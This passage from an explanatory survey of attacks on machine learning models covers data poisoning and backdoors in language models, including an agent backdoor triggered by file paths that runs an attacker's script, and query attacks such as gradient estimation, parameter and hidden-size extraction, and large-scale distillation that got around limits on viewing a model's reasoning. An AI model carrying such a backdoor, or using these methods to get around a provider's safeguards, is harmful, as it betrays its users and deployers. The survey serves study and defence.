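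The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, but the model still refused them when it was missing. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public interface, behaved the same way.

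### The number depends on the behaviour

Later fine-tuning studies support the idea that a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, but their estimates of that number differ widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that attempted to train a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a much lower threshold for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train in place of the whole model. The attack success rate rose above 90% with 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and with 15 or fewer in a model with 7 billion.

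The figure of 250 was measured for one kind of backdoor and may not apply to language models in general. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

Model size doesn't have a uniform effect either. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier fine-tuning study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. In *ToxScreen* (2026), the effect of size varied by backdoor. A backdoor that suppressed refusals worked in 72% to 82% of attempts on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but stayed weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. One that caused misclassification reached nearly 100% in the smallest models but only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. A third, which steered the sentiment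 of answers, worked at four sizes up to 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

### A backdoor that runs a command

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, which every deployed assistant has gone through. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They tried to get an agent that operates a computer through text commands to download and run a script from the attacker's server. This is far more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish, because the attacker can replace the script at any time without touching the model again.

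Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages, starting with the usual imitation and preference training and ending with practice on command-line tasks that a program could check.

They compared two triggers. The first was a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The second was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which one of its employees might type without the attacker's help. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command, averaged over three training runs. In the columns for 32 tries, a test prompt counts as a success if at least one try produced the command.

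| Parameters | File path, per try | File path, 32 tries | Rare string, per try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure therefore corresponds to a success rate of about one in two per try. Hu and colleagues prefer the measure based on 32 tries because many users will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Comparing the two measures also shows that successes cluster in certain prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per try, then $1-(1-0.018)^{32}$, or about 44% of prompts, would succeed at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so most prompts were close to safe and a few were quite vulnerable.

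Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the imitation stage, 91.3% after the preference stage and 92.7% at the end. Before post-training, the rate was very erratic and averaged only 30.2%, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had, so the models had learned the general pattern. Without a trigger, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

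The wording of the poison greatly affected the attack's success. The figures in the table come from documents that state a rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note mentioning that a certain path calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues also tried the older method of demonstrations, in which each document is a mock conversation where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. At 4 billion parameters, demonstrations with the file path succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in 32 tries, and demonstrations with the rare string succeeded on none.

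Their explanation is that a demonstration teaches the model a habit tied to one format, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a stated rule is learned as a fact that the model can apply in formats that weren't in its training data. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it does show that an attacker doesn't need text that looks like a chat log, which would be easier to filter out.

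A poison rate of 0.1% is large compared with what the nonsense backdoor needed. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with a rate of 0.0005%, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model, success over 32 tries was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% for the matching run at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted the nonsense backdoor in the pretrained model, yet they had little effect on the finished agent. Success was even lower, at 0.8%, with a larger dose of 0.01%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise because they ran each low dose only once. They did not try low doses with the more effective file-path trigger.

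### Opinions fade where backdoors persist

Larger models kept more of the poison in these experiments, but Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, found the opposite when they trained models on such comments. The comments favoured one company over a rival, in three pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and contained no trigger. They pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then post-trained each in a single stage on clean data. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the rise in that preference, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

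| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% poison | Before post-training, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The figures from before post-training mostly fit the fixed-number hypothesis, though Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect grows with model size. This fits the hypothesis because larger models in this study train on more text, so the same share contains more poison. Two models that saw similar amounts of poison also showed similar effects, despite a tenfold difference in rate. The model with 65 million parameters saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens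 at 0.01%, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. The one with 709 million saw about 284,000 at 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the 150-million model's preference by 16.0 points, while 520,000 raised the largest model's by only 11.2.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after post-training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

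Differences in the amount of poisoned data can't explain the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. At 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, compared with 100 million for each agent. Because they kept the poisoned share fixed, their larger models were trained on more poisoned data than the smaller ones, which should have strengthened the effect. The length of post-training doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the agents kept their backdoor through three stages of it.

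The choice of metric explains a little of the difference between these results. Counting the best of 32 tries makes a backdoor look stronger than it is on a typical try, but the agents' success per try also rose steeply with size. Each of Graf and colleagues' scores is based on 60 comparisons, so the gap between the two largest models (0.9 and 2.6) amounts to a single comparison and is too small to be meaningful. The overall decline is better supported, because it appeared with all three text formats they tried.

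The most plausible explanation is the trigger. Post-training conversations almost never contain it, so they do little to change the model's response to it. A general preference for one company can show up in any conversation that compares products, so training on ordinary chat may remove it. The variety of the poisoned data may matter too. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from thousands of topics in dozens of styles. Graf and colleagues used 40 short questions and answers for each pair of companies and repeated them many thousands of times, which resembles the demonstrations that left hardly any trace in the agents. Settling the matter would require training the same model with the same recipe both with and without a trigger, which neither study did.

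False medical claims are another kind of poison that needs no trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used public dataset, with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The researchers attacked some medical concepts and left others alone as controls. The study's supplement shows that terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are common in the dataset, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. A tiny share of the whole dataset can therefore be a large share of the training text about one drug. The share about that drug may matter more to whether a model learns a false claim, since true statements about the drug directly contradict it.

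### Damage to the whole model

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting text in general. This damage is a different quantity from the success of a backdoor, and here the poison rate is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how it grows with the poison rate $\varepsilon$. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with either gibberish or unwanted French, at higher rates than backdoor studies use, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, over a matching clean model. The results roughly followed a power law:

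$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Halder and colleagues first prove what the exponent $a$ should be if everything depends smoothly on the poison rate. Picture the loss on clean data as a bowl, with a fully trained clean model at the bottom. A little poison moves the lowest point of the combined loss sideways by a distance proportional to the poison rate, say $k\varepsilon$. The bottom of a bowl is flat, so a small sideways move costs almost nothing at first, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. If $h$ is the curvature of the bowl, then

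$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(k\varepsilon)^2$$

The damage grows with the square of the amount of poison, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The proof assumes that the loss functions are smooth enough to expand as power series, that the clean model is exactly at the optimum, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Under those conditions, the exponent must be a whole number.

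The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length, so at least one condition must fail in practice. One possible reason is that developers stop training before the model reaches a minimum of the loss. The loss surface still slopes at that point, so a sideways move raises the loss in proportion to the move's length, which gives an exponent of 1. But 1 is also a whole number, so stopping early can't be the full explanation.

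Halder and colleagues instead point to the many directions in which the bowl is almost flat. Training settles steep directions quickly and flat ones very slowly, and the flat ones are also where a little poison can push the parameters furthest. As the training time $T$ grows, the part of the clean signal that the model has yet to learn shrinks like $T^{-\beta}$, while the influence of the poison grows like $\varepsilon T^{\gamma}$. The two are equal when $T$ is about $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and each then has size $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Since the damage goes with the square, this gives

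$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

For example, if $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the exponent is 4/3, so a tenth of the poison does about 1/22 of the damage instead of 1/100. Halder and colleagues found signs of such a long tail of flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters.

Halder and colleagues can solve the problem exactly only for a simplified regression model, in which the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one case it is 1 when data are plentiful and 1/2 when they are scarce, because a single poisoned example can then outweigh the few clean ones that bear on the same parameter. They present the extension to language models as a hypothesis. It requires further assumptions, including that training happens to last about as long as the two effects take to balance.

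Poisoning can give a model a backdoor without lowering its general performance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in fine-tuning where adding clean data makes a fixed amount of poison more effective. Neither hypothesis about dose accounts for this, since they treat clean data as either diluting the poison or irrelevant. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The resulting 5,000 examples contained that name and lists of numbers, but no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from such material if it starts from the same parameters as the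 model that wrote it.

A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these 5,000 examples never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A new copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never for other names. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause. When they held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the mix, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all the data was poison.

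They explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data. The task is a much larger part of the prompt than the name, so the model ties the trait to the task, and the trait stays hidden in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that appears when the name is present is

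$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

In this formula, $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, while $a$ and $c$ measure how much the training procedure resists linking the poisoned behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and adding them does not change $L$. This is consistent with the experiment, in which the German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

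The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, all under an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Adding clean examples under a normal instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the original instruction was present. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding clean examples raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that were absent from the poisoned data.

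This complicates the fixed-number hypothesis but doesn't overturn it. Even with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German backdoor. When poison became so rare that a typical batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the effect again. Clean data also dilute poison that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trait almost stopped passing between models once a quarter of the data came from a clean source. Souly and colleagues probably wouldn't have noticed any strengthening in their fine-tuning experiments, because they paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, so the contrast was always there. A batch of data can look harmless when a developer tests it alone and still plant a backdoor when combined with other data.

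### How far the results reach

All of these pretraining experiments used models far smaller than the frontier systems of 2026, with at most 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues used datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range. A dataset of 11 trillion tokens would be another 42 times larger, so assuming that 250 documents would still be enough means extending the trend about as far again as anyone has measured it. Some fine-tuning studies used models with 70 billion parameters or more, but those models had already finished pretraining.

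The main obstacle to these experiments is the computing power they need, since every dose and every repetition requires a new pretraining run. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 high-end graphics processors for one run of their largest model. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack's success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. Experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest the opposite for poison without a trigger, but they stop at 1.3 billion parameters.

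None of these experiments, including the two strongest, planted a backdoor with a few hundred documents and then found it working reliably in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but only in models that had not been through post-training. A backdoor can survive post-training, as Hu and colleagues showed, but they needed about 500,000 documents to get high success rates.

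The experiments also left out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model sees mostly high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this stage would affect poisoning. Their backdoor always produced the same command. A coding agent that inserted a different, subtle weakness into each program it wrote would be harder to catch, and they leave open whether poisoned web text could teach a model to do that.

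## What an attacker can do by sending queries

An attacker who can't contribute any training data can still learn a great deal about a trained model by querying it. The attacker knows each input and sees the output, so the only unknowns are the parameters that connect them, and each new query adds another equation in those parameters.

A more detailed answer can reveal more to an attacker. A filter that replies only "spam" or "not spam" reveals at most one bit. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Amazon's prediction service gave probabilities to 16 significant digits, which can hold about 53 bits. Developers can't remove such detail without making the product worse, because customers need to treat a probability of 0.51 differently from one of 0.99.

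### Estimating a gradient from outputs

To make an image classifier get a picture wrong, an attacker with white-box access calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. An attacker with black-box access can measure the gradient instead. The attacker makes one colour value of one pixel slightly larger and queries the model, makes it slightly smaller and queries again, then compares the two losses. This is the method of finite differences:

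$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x + s\,e_i) - L(x - s\,e_i)}{2s}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $s$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ selects the $i$-th value. The attacker computes the loss from the probability the model returns. Suppose $s$ is 0.01 and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.900 for the brighter version and 0.902 for the darker one. The losses, $-\ln 0.900$ and $-\ln 0.902$, are about 0.1054 and 0.1031, so $g_i$ is about 0.11. Since $g_i$ is positive, brightening that pixel raises the loss.

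A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one full estimate of the gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the minimum that Google let model owners charge in 2016, that would have cost about $150. An attack usually needs several estimates, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

Later methods use fewer queries because they don't compute an exact gradient. The attacker only needs a direction in which the loss rises, and testing a random pattern that changes all 150,528 values at once takes two queries, the same as testing a single value. If the attacker tests $n$ random patterns at right angles to one another and combines the results, the loss rises about $\sqrt{n/d}$ as fast in the combined direction as in the steepest one, where $d$ is the number of input values. With 500 patterns, or 1,000 queries, that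 is $\sqrt{500/150{,}528}$, or about 6% of the steepest rise, for 0.3% of the queries an exact gradient needs. Much of the change to the picture is in directions that don't raise the loss, so the attacker may have to alter the picture more visibly.

The attacker can also use fewer queries by changing blocks of pixels together. Dividing the picture into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels leaves only 768 values to test, which takes 1,536 queries. An attacker can also fool a system that returns only a label, by starting from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moving it step by step towards the intended one, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong.

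Transfer from a substitute model can reduce the number of queries to almost none, because the attacker does all the calculation on the substitute and sends the target only the finished picture. Transfer often works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar boundaries between categories, though Szegedy and colleagues found that success varied widely between pairs of models. Attackers can improve their odds by designing one change that fools several substitutes, or by training the substitute on the target's answers. If the transferred picture fails, the attacker can still start the query method from the substitute's gradient, which is a better first guess than a random pattern.

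### Repeating one mistake

Evasion research usually measures how often an attacker can alter a randomly chosen image so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that many attackers don't need a high success rate. Because a deployed model's parameters stay fixed, an attacker who finds one input that fools it can keep sending that input, and it will work every time.

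Goodfellow's example is a classifier of small colour photographs that is wrong 2% of the time. An attacker who sends ordinary test pictures finds a mistake after 50 on average. If the attacker may send 10,000 pictures and repeats that one for the remaining 9,950, the model is wrong 99.51% of the time. In general, a model with error rate $r$ that receives $m$ pictures has an error rate under attack of about

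$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

To keep this below 5% over 10,000 pictures, the model could make only about one error in 10,000 on ordinary data. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it generally doesn't lower the error rate on ordinary pictures and sometimes raises it. Randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, but a prompt that produces a bad answer 60% of the time will keep doing so.

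Query attacks are more serious when a failed attempt carries little risk for the attacker. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. In one, someone tries to get past a guarded entrance wearing patterned glasses that confuse face recognition, and risks arrest at every attempt. In the other, someone uses anonymous accounts to test fake images against a detector, and can try thousands before publishing one that passes. The detector's approval then makes the fake more credible. But if the face recognition system is on sale, the first attacker can buy a copy and search for mistakes at home.

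Goodfellow proposed defending a model by having it keep changing after deployment, so that an input that caused a mistake before may not cause one again. The article is a research agenda and offers only a toy version of this defence. Changing a model in response to its inputs also gives attackers a way to alter it.

### Solving for a model's parameters

For a simple model, an attacker can recover the parameters by solving equations. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability. With two features, the model is

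$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

The second form is linear in the three unknowns, so three queries are enough. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b$ |
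| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b$ |

The first answer gives the bias. Subtracting it from the other two answers gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, so the attacker has an exact copy of the model.

An attacker can copy a logistic regression model with $d$ features in $d + 1$ queries, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues copied such models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. At Google's minimum price, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. They also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which they had trained in their own accounts so that nobody else lost anything. Copying one of the Amazon models took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

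More complex models take more queries because they have more unknowns and the equations are no longer linear. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Rounding the model's answers, the obvious defence, doesn't help much. In the example above, an attacker who uses the three-decimal probabilities as printed gets weights of 2.000 and −0.996. With two decimals, the weights are still 1.95 and −0.98. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on this kind of attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked much better than an attack using labels alone.

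An attacker needs even more queries if the system returns only labels, without probabilities. The attacker then has to search for inputs where the label flips, since those lie on the boundary that the weights define. Lowd and Meek had described such a search for spam filters. For models with two classes, the search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations, and for some models with more classes it took 100 times as many. The extra queries would deter an attacker who only wants to avoid paying per query, but perhaps not one who wants to get past a fraud detector.

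### Measuring the hidden size of a production language model

Tramèr and colleagues' equations don't scale to a model with billions of parameters, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can still recover exact facts about such a model, starting from its last layer.

Just before predicting the next token, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the hidden size. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. A typical model has a hidden size of a few thousand and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

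Suppose that the hidden size is 2 and the vocabulary has 5 tokens. Every answer is a list of 5 scores, but the model can only produce it by mixing the two columns of $W$ in different amounts. Two unrelated answers therefore fix all the possibilities, and any third answer is a combination of them. The number of independent lists in a collection is its rank, so for answers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to $n$ different prompts

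$$\text{rank}\,[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n] = \min(n, h)$$

The attacker keeps sending prompts until the rank stops rising, and its final value is the hidden size. Because computers round numbers, in practice the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. In a test on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came within one of the true size, 2,048. The same calculation reveals $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

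Production systems didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to any token's score to steer the output. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to raise four chosen tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, read off their scores relative to the reference, and then repeated the process with the next four.

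With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models in early 2024. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, and extracting the whole last layer cost $4 and $12. Finding the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of these two versions would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they didn't do it.

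OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense the paper suggests is to forbid using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker with only the bias can still raise a token's score until the model outputs it, then infer the original score from the size of the increase. Removing the bias feature would block this method, but some customers have legitimate uses for the feature.

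A provider can also disguise the rank. Carlini and colleagues propose adding meaningless extra dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores with a technique borrowed from watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in a model's text. The alterations must be large enough to spoil the rank estimate and small enough to leave the text usable.

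The 2024 attack did little practical damage. A model's hidden size is a clue to its total size, which companies keep secret, but the last layer is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it.

### Copying what a model can do

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities rather than its exact parameters. Distillation, which means training another model on the target's answers, is enough to copy those abilities. It requires only the text that every customer receives, without output probabilities or knowledge of the target's design.

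Several US companies reported in February 2026 that competitors were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to the policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models.

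Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and over 23 million to Moonshot. In all, it describes campaigns by seven laboratories based in China.

The main target was Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. A student model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Anthropic therefore withholds the raw reasoning and returns only a coded reference to it, which its servers can look up if the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, submitted them in new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory tested over 12,000 different ways of asking for the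 reasoning. Most failed, and it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model Kimi received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Some of this traffic also served customers, so the totals are not a count of training examples.

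The US government has backed the accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

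China's Ministry of Commerce rejected this as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had described an earlier accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back China's progress. He was quoted in Chen and Zhang's newspaper article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

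In its statement, the ministry defends distillation in general, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but doesn't address the fake accounts or the relayed customers. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, which rest on network addresses, payment details and account records that it holds. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. Several companies and agencies describe large-scale copying, so the evidence that it took place is fairly strong. It is much less certain how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models' ability, because nobody has published a comparison with the same models trained without the copied data.

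### Whether altered answers stop distillation

A provider could try to make its answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. Jiang (2026) tested nine such defences in *DistillGuard*. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model used in place of a commercial one, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, altered them according to each defence, and trained a separate copy of the student on each altered set. The table gives results for the strongest version of each defence. The last column gives the teacher's maths score after its answers were altered, which shows the harm to honest customers.

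| Defence | Student, maths | Student, coding | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

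Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that code is unaffected because a program already contains its own solution steps. Small differences in the table mean little. The coding test has 164 problems, so the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems.

Paraphrasing failed because a model trained on a reworded correct answer still learns the same thing. For the same reason, rewriting web pages does little to remove planted opinions from training data.

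These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the student was already a capable model, so its high score after training on altered answers partly reflects abilities it already had. The defence might do more against a student that had to learn everything from the teacher. Second, the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although Jiang describes the defence as deleting the working from a finished response and keeping the final answer, which shouldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The fall suggests that the deletion also lost or garbled many answers. If so, the student trained on bad answers as well as answers without working, and the experiment overstates both the protection and the loss of accuracy for customers.

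Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and an attacker who used every response without checking it. A more careful attacker could check answers with a calculator or a test program and discard the wrong ones. The three US agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. This is more promising than altering everyone's responses because honest customers lose nothing if the suspicion is right. The provider can therefore corrupt far more than 30% of the answers. But the agencies also report that the distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

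### Recovering training data

Queries can also reveal what a model was trained on. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, finding that the file was in the training data reveals the patient's diagnosis.

The method relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the examples used. An unusually low loss therefore suggests that the model has seen the record before. The loss alone is a poor test, though, because some text is easy for any model to predict. A better test subtracts it from the loss of similar models that never saw the record:

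$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{reference}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x)$$

A common phrase might have a loss of 0.3 in both the reference models and the target. Its score, the reference loss minus the target loss, is then 0. A private letter with a loss of 2.0 in the reference models and 1.2 in the target scores 0.8, which suggests that the letter was in the target's training data. For a large language model the difference is often small, because a typical document appears only once or a few times among trillions of tokens. Text repeated many times in the training data is easier to detect.

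An attacker can also recover training text they don't already have. A model that has memorised a passage gives a high probability to each next word, so prompting it with the opening words can be enough to make it produce the rest. An attacker who doesn't know the opening can generate large amounts of text and use the membership test to pick out passages the model probably memorised.

Extraction can reduce the number of queries such attacks need. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier method searched for the picture that the model most confidently matched to each person, which took about 800,000 queries for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a copy of the model, then ran the search on the copy without querying the original again. The recovered faces looked the same as those from an attack on the original. The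 search worked because the model, unlike a language model, had a separate category for each person in its data, so the most typical picture of a category was a picture of that person.

The distillation campaigns of 2026 exposed private data more directly. According to Anthropic, the conversations that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed into Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Those people had typed this information into what they thought was a different company's model.

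### Limiting and detecting queries

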